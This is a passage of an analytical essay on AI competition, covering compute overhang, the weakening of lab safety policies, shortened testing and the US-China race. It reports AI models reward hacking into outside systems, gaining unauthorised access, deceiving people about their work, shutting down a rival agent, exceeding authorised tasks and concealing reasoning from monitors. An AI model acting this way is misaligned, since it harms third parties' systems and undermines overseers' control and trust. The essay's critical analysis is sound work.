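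The search is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The idea can be tested only on technologies that something external stopped while their main input kept improving, and there were probably few of those among the hundreds of graphs. A reader of AI Impacts also suggested that most technologies don't develop an overhang because their progress is limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI progress may be limited by compute. Sutskever's 2017 estimate that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly also suggests that compute limits AI progress.

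The spread of the web, described in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), is a possible exception. The web went from an obscure technical standard to a household name very quickly because many people already had computers and modems. It shows how fast a technology can spread when the hardware is already in place, but it isn't a case of restraint backfiring, because nobody had paused the web's development.

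### Halving research costs four months

Gan's race model gives a sense of how much a slowdown achieves while chips keep arriving. In it, a company that puts 50% of its compute into capability research gets through the takeoff period in 18 months. If *x* is the share it uses and *T* the number of months it takes, then

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50% ÷ *x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The 12 is the number of months research speed takes to double. Compute doubles every six months, but in the model a company has to quadruple its research compute to double its research speed.

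Suppose the company halves its research effort, reducing its share to 25%. The square root is then 1.41 and the final bracket is 1.83, so the right-hand side is 3.59 and *T* is 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months, which Gan attributes to a slower company having more compute when it reaches each later stage.

Growing compute is only part of the reason, however. Each version of the calculation assumes that the takeoff period would last 18 months at full speed. If speed rose in direct proportion to compute, and compute never grew, halving the share would double the time to 36 months. Diminishing returns alone reduce that to 25.5 months, and adding compute that doubles every six months reduces it further, to 22.1. With a nine-month doubling time, which is closer to Epoch's figures for the world as a whole, the result is 22.9 months. The calculation therefore supports the idea that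 growing compute partly offsets a slowdown, but most of the offset comes from the assumption that each extra chip adds less speed than the last.

Gan also assumes that compute keeps growing whatever the companies do. Fourfold growth a year matches OpenAI's recent rate, but OpenAI achieved it partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch estimates that once the leading companies use most of those chips, growth at that rate would require spending on chips and data centres, already approaching $1 trillion, to more than double every year.

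The same equations can also be used to test OpenAI's claim about starting early. If the takeoff period begins a year sooner, when the company has a quarter as much compute, it lasts 26.6 months instead of 18 and ends only 3.4 months sooner. This is what Altman hoped for, since the dangerous period becomes longer and slower. But if the race also brings the chips forward by a year, the company starts early with as much compute as it would have had later. The takeoff period then lasts 18 months as before and ends a full year sooner, and the benefit of starting early is gone. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but the surge in chip sales after ChatGPT suggests that racing brings many chips forward.

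### Pausing research while chips keep coming

Overhang is an objection to stopping research while chip production continues. The objection is much weaker if both slow down together. The table applies Gan's equations to a 12-month pause in capability research at the start of the takeoff period, after which the company returns to full speed.

| What happens to compute | Time from restart to end of takeoff | Total, including the pause |
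| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every six months throughout | 11.2 months | 23.2 months |
| Doubles every nine months throughout | 12.7 months | 24.7 months |
| Stays level during the pause, then doubles every six months | 18 months | 30 months |

In the top row, the pause delays the end by only about five months, because the 18 months of progress that remained take only 11 months after the pause. That is a real overhang, though not an overnight jump. When compute stays level, the pause delays the end by the full year, and progress afterwards is no faster than it would have been without the pause.

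Squeezing isn't necessarily harmful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) finds that the pause in the top row would lower the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even if safety researchers learned nothing from it, because the company would spend less time with its most dangerous models. Under the same assumption, a pause that begins after month 12.8 would raise the danger, because the company would spend the year holding a model that was already dangerous. But Gan assumes that the speed of a capability gain doesn't affect its risk. If haste makes each gain riskier, as people who worry about overhang think, the faster catch-up could increase the danger.

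Limiting the share of compute used for capability research can also prevent the jump, without making fewer chips. After a year's pause, the company in Gan's scenario has four times as much compute, so if it restarts with 12.5% of it in capability research instead of 50%, it follows the same 18-month path as before. It can use the rest for customers and safety research. Altman's 2023 essay, which warned about overhang, also suggested something similar, that the most advanced developers might agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models.

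Some current proposals would slow research while companies keep building data centres. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests minimum shares of compute for uses other than capability research. IFP, a think tank, recommends preparing to work with other countries to manage the risks of automated AI research, and wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in America. Companies would keep using their chips under rules like these, but could switch them back to capability research as soon as the rules lapsed.

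Growing compute also makes a pause harder to police. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Two years into a joint pause, it would need only 5.7 months, leaving the other side less time to notice cheating and respond. Making fewer chips would slow this decline in catch-up time but leave less compute for customers and safety research.

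*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk, so there would be no fixed date on which everyone rushed to restart. The agreement could still collapse, and the damage would then depend partly on how many chips had piled up while it lasted.

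## What competition has done to safety promises, testing and releases

Competition could lead a company to promise less, test less, or release a model it would otherwise have held back. The promises are the easiest to check because companies publish them with dates.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional promises about catastrophic risk. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. It promised to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the relevant level's procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this as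 a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic was able to keep the promise for more than two years. In May 2025 it switched on its third level of safeguards, including classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had managed this alone at reasonable cost, and that the earlier policy had led it to build stronger safeguards.

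Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

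The new version still includes promises to delay, but they depend on where Anthropic stands in the race. They cover models that could dramatically speed up research, which for now means making two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

| Anthropic's position if its safeguards fall short | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly ahead of everyone | Pause | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it loses its lead |
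| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause | No promise to delay |

In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams have the most reason to cut corners when they are close together, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy drops the promise to pause in just that situation. If Anthropic went ahead mainly because its rivals posed similar risks anyway, it would still need approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of the board, and it would have to publish a comparison with its competitors.

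Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. It found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic also said the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a report by the think tank RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

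These are good reasons to rewrite the policy, but they don't explain why Anthropic dropped the pause. When a threshold was ambiguous, Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards. The difficulty of the later safeguards is hardly a separate reason, because the pause existed for the case in which Anthropic couldn't build them in time. A company without rivals could wait until they were ready, but a company with rivals could fall behind, so competition was probably the main reason Anthropic gave up the unilateral pause. Anthropic more or less admits this, though it adds that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals didn't, had not yet arisen.

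The change might still have been right, because keeping the promise could raise the total risk if a pause would only let a more dangerous company take the lead. But Anthropic itself would be judging how dangerous its rivals were, with the same incentives that biased its estimate of its own safety.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Anthropic was valued at around $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. The company had closed a $30 billion funding round only 12 days before dropping it. The article concedes that the dates don't prove that money caused the change. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic was then refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, at a real risk to its business. That makes it unlikely that the company dropped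 the promise simply because it was giving in to the government.

The original promise was also softer than many people believed. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and from October 2024 a footnote warned that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an article in the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that abandoning them openly was more honest than breaking them quietly. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

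### When a rival's carelessness is an excuse

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, following Anthropic's example. In the February 2025 version, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its decision to adopt them might depend on whether other organisations did the same.

OpenAI added a similar exception two months later. The company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's. Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life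 Institute, according to Fortune (2025).

By then all three companies had stated in writing when a competitor's behaviour could justify weaker safeguards. These exceptions only allowed them to lower their standards, but one company's use of its exception could trigger another's. If OpenAI relaxed its requirements because of a careless newcomer, Google could cite OpenAI's decision to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's condition that it stay safer than the rival would slow this decline in standards but might not stop it.

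Whether a rival's weak safeguards excuse a company for loosening its own depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will provide it. If a rival's model already does, strict safeguards on a second model prevent much less harm than they otherwise would.

Loss of control is different, because each company's system could escape its makers separately. If two careless companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this way, the chance that at least one does is 19%. A third, equally careless company raises the total to 27.1%, adding 8.1 percentage points. It would have added 10 points if its rivals had been perfectly safe, so their carelessness excuses very little of its own. Anthropic's claim in a 2024 footnote that the added risk would be small is fairly convincing for misuse but weak for loss of control, the danger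 its founders feared most.

### From six months of testing to a few days

The Decoder noted that OpenAI announced its exception shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but that some had less than a week for the reasoning model o3 in 2025. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep up with rivals. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

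OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. In its updated framework, it said that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests had to keep up. Experts would still carry out "deep dives". This answer is reasonable for a small update to a model that testers already know well, but less reassuring for a new kind of model, because automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. The GPT-4 tester's account suggests that some dangers take people weeks to find.

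The clearest evidence that competition with a specific rival rushed a model's safety testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into a single week. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's event. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

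Other companies released models before publishing safety reports on them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 with no published safety tests, which Samuel Marks of Anthropic called reckless. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a report in August. A late report prevents outsiders from objecting before customers have the model, though it doesn't prove that the testing was poor.

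Fast progress also undermines testing even when companies don't shorten the tests. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of how much its models help people with dangerous biology. It reports that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company could therefore test every model carefully and still learn mainly about models it has already replaced.

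### Models that companies held back

Anthropic gave up some of its lead in 2026 to delay the release of a powerful model. It had its first Mythos-class models in February, but announced in April that it wouldn't yet release Claude Mythos to the public because the model was so good at finding unknown flaws in software. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic instead gave it to cybersecurity firms, so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. General release followed in June, once Anthropic had stronger safeguards against misuse.

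Dario Amodei later wrote, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, that Anthropic had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" and that releasing the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense. Competition alone would have favoured an early release. But there were reasons besides safety to wait. A company whose product set off a wave of attacks could expect lawsuits and angry governments, and some people suspected that Anthropic's warnings were meant to raise its valuation. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got around the restriction and into the model on the day of the announcement.

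A company can still use a model that it withholds from customers. Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview to speed up their work in March. The delay gave other people time to fix their software, as intended, but did little to slow the development of Anthropic's next model.

Anthropic's other delay did hold up development. The Indian Express (2026) reports that the company put off the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. Theft is a safety problem because a thief could remove the model's safeguards, but it is also a commercial problem, so a company that cared only about its trade secrets might have done the same. Anthropic told investors that strengthening safeguards can delay new models and hurt its position against competitors, so it knew the delay was a commercial risk.

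OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as self-protection of that kind. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. News of the decision came six days after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, when OpenAI had a strong competitive reason to respond with a new model.

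OpenAI was in a better position to wait than it might have been a few months earlier. GPT-6 Astra was selling well, and customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. After the summer's security failures, another incident would also have been very damaging. These considerations probably made the decision easier, but OpenAI still acted on a bad test result. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

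The Mythos delay lasted about four months, and the other two seem to have lasted a month or two each. Judging by its accounts, Anthropic can afford delays of that length. In February, it removed from its policy a promise to stop for as long as its safeguards were inadequate. Keeping that promise might have meant losing its place at the frontier. Competition seems to leave much more room for delays that a company expects to end soon than for a pause of unknown length.

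### Whether the feared harms have begun

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, traces the attack to several causes. According to OpenAI, the attack was a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test it had set them. Models in training and testing often find unintended ways to get a good score, which is known as reward hacking. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be unusually persistent, which is useful for work but can make such behaviour worse. It had switched off certain safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it believes the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the attack as unsafe.

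OpenAI's timeline raises the question of whether it was moving too fast, although the company does not include that among its lessons for security or alignment. An internal team noticed in late May, weeks before the attack in July, that models under test had reached the open internet. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI nevertheless let the evaluation run.

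People in a hurry might well ignore a warning like that. But the team that saw it may also have had no clear way to raise the alarm, and OpenAI's plan to centralise its incident response suggests that this was part of the problem. Or the team may have thought the behaviour harmless. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need evidence of what employees were thinking at the time, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none. Haste is a plausible cause, but nobody has established that it was the actual one.

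Some of OpenAI's own people are worried about its pace and carefulness. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, writing in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and so had a good view of how it presented its test results, resigned that autumn. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough, and that the remedy had to include their culture as well as rules and laws. A weak safety culture isn't necessarily a result of competition, however, since a company with no rivals can be careless too.

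Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. One outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected. The models also lacked their usual safeguards, which is normal in this kind of test.

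One of the four cases dated from January 2026, and Anthropic's first search missed it. Staff found it only in August, while gathering records to show METR. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found nothing else as serious. The mistake doesn't look like a product of racing, but nobody noticed its consequences for seven months. Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that letter. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

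These events are a mild form of loss of control. AI systems pursued goals in ways their makers hadn't intended, and for a while nobody stopped them. People regained control, and the damage fell far short of an existential catastrophe. The attacks happened during tests meant to reveal dangerous abilities, so a company that skipped such tests to move faster would have avoided these incidents and learned less. The incidents are good evidence that controlling AI systems is a real technical problem, but much weaker evidence that competition made it worse.

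### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic published a new risk report in August 2026. The Japanese ITmedia article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low". In controlled experiments, Claude Mythos 5 had misled people about the quality of its work and shut down an agent that was competing with it for resources.

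On 20 October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess, in agreement with Anthropic, was that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

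The review was fairly brief and was based on Anthropic's internal version of the report rather than an independent investigation. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments, so the criticism probably wasn't softened much.

Part of the weakness is scientific, since even a slower company would lack a reliable test for whether a capable model is hiding something. Other problems look more like failures of routine care. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several from the August report, including one in which agents had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring. Anthropic had also repeatedly let training reward or penalise models' written reasoning, which can teach models to conceal their reasoning. More time might have prevented these mistakes, though neither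 METR nor Anthropic seems to have identified haste as the cause.

METR disagreed with the company more directly about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much better access to internal data, again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but said the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company had changed its threshold for automated research since February. Better evidence may have justified the change, and the company had complained for months that its thresholds were hard to apply. But it also had a commercial reason to prefer the reading under which it had not yet crossed one.

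The October reviewers took reassurance mostly from what Anthropic's models couldn't yet do, and that reassurance weakens as the models become more capable. Anthropic is also improving its models faster than before, which leaves less time to build effective safeguards.

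## Rivalry between states and the concentration of power

So far the competitors have been companies, but governments, which have armies and more money than any start-up, also read the companies' warnings. A government that believes AI will determine who dominates the world, and could be disastrous in the wrong hands, may well conclude that its own country must have it first. Altman reasoned the same way about Google in 2015.

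The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes two stories about AI that call for opposite policies, though many of the most influential people in AI policy want to believe both. In one, AI is so dangerous that all countries must slow down together. In the other, China is an adversary that America has to beat, so America must go as fast as it can.

### Where the race with China came from

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing to China began in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The New Yorker reported that in the same year, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

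People who worried about existential risk also influenced policy. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer, citing WIRED, lists among the officials behind the controls Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic. After ChatGPT, senior officials grew more worried that AGI might be near, arrive suddenly and give the first country to build it lasting dominance. Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million, funded two of the research institutes that seem to have shaped their thinking. (Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it is also Transformer's main funder.)

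The idea of a race would have spread without the people who feared AGI. Mark Zuckerberg used Chinese competition as an argument against regulation in 2018, Palantir and Scale AI used it to argue for more military spending on AI, and some of Trump's advisers want to beat China even though they don't think AGI is near. The people who feared AGI mainly added the idea of a finish line, after which nobody can ever overtake the winner. That makes coming second look intolerable, whereas a country that falls behind in an ordinary technology can catch up later.

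China may not be racing to build AGI or superintelligence. Transformer reports that the country's main AI strategy mentions neither, and that its government has not gathered the nation's compute into one project. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but Zhipu has raised only around $2 billion. In October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concluded that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This is decent evidence of what Beijing has wanted so far, but it could change its plans quickly if it became frightened.

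### The case against an authoritarian lead

Amodei has argued since 2024 that a coalition of democracies should build powerful AI quickly, keep the best chips from its rivals, and offer them a share of the benefits if they become more democratic. In January 2026 he wrote that if every company in the democratic world slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he described China as an autocracy that runs a high-tech surveillance state and as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI.

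Two critics of the racing argument, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, also share this fear. They agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, provided that America stays a liberal democracy.

Anthropic's main proposal is to control access to advanced chips. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) called access to these chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Amodei has used the same point to defend regulation at home, saying the real risk to American leadership was filling Chinese data centres with American chips, not a state law that applied only to the largest AI companies.

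Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because it competes with cheap Chinese models and doesn't sell chips. Nvidia, which sells them, calls the controls misguided.

The controls' record is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has about ten times as much compute as China and that its advantage is growing. But NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Chinese developers have narrowed the gap in model abilities, and that Beijing has avoided buying even some chips that Trump is willing to sell, to help its own industry develop. A writer in the Washington Examiner argues that the controls strengthened China's determination to make its own chips. The controls may limit China's compute now while also giving it a reason to build a chip industry that will make them useless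 later.

A policy like this is most attractive to someone who thinks the next few years will be decisive. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that the crucial date keeps moving. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and a later Anthropic paper moved the date to 2028. A delay of a year or so is a reason to consider what the controls will do after the supposed deadline passes, though it hardly refutes the forecast.

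### How Beijing and Washington received the pacing essay

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei tried to combine restraint with staying ahead. The last step of his plan was for democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments on the pace of AI, as far as they could verify compliance. He also asked the US government to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible".

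The two requests are consistent, because a country can give up some of its lead for safety only if it is far ahead. Beijing, though, saw the same measures as an attempt to make the lead permanent. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called the essay fearmongering, and that the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to compute.

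China's commerce ministry said the essay was further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post almost as government policy. One possible reason, according to Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, is that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as a technology that decides national security and the future of civilisation.

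Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article that weekend about the threat from foreign AI. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi*, a Polish report, says he gave Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new dangers to cybersecurity. This is a fairly direct case of safety-motivated companies alarming a rival state, more through their products than through their warnings.

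Trump rejected the essay for almost the opposite reason. He called the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, and said that the only safeguard AI needed was a strong and wise president. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. So the two governments whose agreement Amodei needed each saw the plan as helping the other. Both were speaking in public ten days before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi, and may have been more flexible in private. The company leaders who backed the essay did not address its demands about China, according to TVN24.

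### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the same assumptions that make a race look necessary also make it self-defeating. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and care above all about survival.

In that case China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. If China could steal the technology, America's lead would disappear. If American security prevented the theft, China might attack the data centres before America finished the project. America could avoid this danger only if China did not understand what was at stake, if America could hide an enormous building programme, or if China thought it had a good chance of winning. But if China did not understand the stakes, America would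 have no race to win, and if China thought it could win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. To give one country a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve too fast for anyone else to keep up, which would leave its developers little time to learn how to control it. An AI able to defeat any foreign army could also defeat its owner's. If the developers did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign governments, and could more easily stage a coup.

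Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. Each country would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a country that races alone gets 2 while the other gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is more than one in nine. The numbers are only illustrative, and the threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only one to hold back. If that outcome counted as −20 instead of 0, a country would have to be more than 72% sure of its rival. Katzke and Futerman therefore put a lot of weight on verification, which would let each side check that the other was keeping an agreement.

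*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, and then adjusts the payoffs in two steps.

| Outcome for one country | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
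| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They first give reasons to place less value on a race between the two. Making AI do what its owners intend would address only one of the dangers they list. People could still misuse obedient AI, a frightened rival could start a war, rapid changes could overwhelm society, and competition could lead people to gradually hand over power to AI systems. Laws and treaties might help with these problems, but they take time however fast AI improves. A race also makes safety research less useful, because discovering that a model is dangerous does little good if the country won't stop in response.

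Racing alone may be less valuable than it seems, because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. Perhaps no single improvement will be decisive, and rivals can steal models or copy their abilities.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. The last column supports this less well than it seems to. Racing scores the same as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a country with no influence over its rival would still do best to race. Their case depends on influence. Suppose the rival is certain to race if this country does. On the numbers in the last column, restraint is better only if it lowers the chance of the rival racing to less than two-thirds. They do argue that racing provokes racing, and that cooperation would bring extra benefits, which would raise the value of mutual restraint. (They also warn against reading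 much into the numbers beyond their order.)

### Giving up the lead

Neither paper offers much comfort to a government that is sure its rival will race whatever it does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what such a government should do, because they consider that certainty unrealistic. Katzke and Futerman illustrate how hard the choice could be. Suppose America thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that China has a 20% chance of building it if America doesn't. If America considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build superintelligence.

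This is a serious objection to stopping alone, because a country that gives up its lead also gives up much of its power to bargain for an agreement, and may never get either back. It is a weaker objection to slowing down by less than the lead. If America has ten times China's compute, it could give half of it to safety research and still have five times as much as China for everything else. *America First* asks whether the United States could pace AI on its own, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also thinks China is too far behind for Amodei's plan to endanger the West's position. But KPBS reports that Chinese models are just as capable by some measures. If America's models are only a few months ahead, it can safely slow down by a few months at most, unless it can use its extra compute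 to pull ahead again.

Some people also doubt that China would keep going if America slowed down. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin describes the belief that it would as one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. Nobody has tested that belief, because America hasn't slowed down.

The China argument also gives American companies little reason to race one another. If the aim is for a democracy to lead, it doesn't matter whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google is in front. An agreement between them to slow down would reduce America's lead over China, but competition between them isn't valuable in itself.

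### The German bomb that never came

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian refugee, acted on a very similar fear. He worried that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and he helped write a letter warning President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. By the summer of 1942, as America was starting its enormous bomb project, Germany had decided not to pursue a bomb on an industrial scale. Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge University, retold the story in his 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?* as a caution to people who worry about AI.

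In November 1944 Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from having a bomb, as Richard Rhodes recounts in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). Joseph Rotblat left the American project around then because it had lost its original purpose, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. Szilárd had organised a petition against using them without first offering Japan public terms of surrender, but President Truman probably never saw it.

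Belfield's other example is Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear strategy when many officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961 new intelligence indicated that the Soviets had four, about a tenth as many as the United States.

The United States started its atomic bomb project out of fear that Germany would build the bomb first. By the time that fear disappeared, the project could continue without it. It had cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, and the bomb could be used in the war with Japan. AI companies have customers, investors and compute contracts, so they too could probably carry on if their original reason vanished.

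The comparison is unfair to the AI companies in some ways. Szilárd could not see what German physicists were doing, whereas anyone can try a Chinese model, so American companies clearly have real competitors. The scientists' warning may also have mattered less than it appears. The American government did little for two years after Einstein's letter, until British research persuaded it that a bomb was practical. The Soviet Union would presumably have built a bomb eventually even without the American project, though it might have taken longer without the American design, much of which its spies copied.

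The comparison also makes the AI companies look better than they should, because an atomic bomb does not pursue goals of its own. The physicists did consider the danger that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk. His colleagues went ahead after calculating that it would not happen, but nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

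### Who would control the winner

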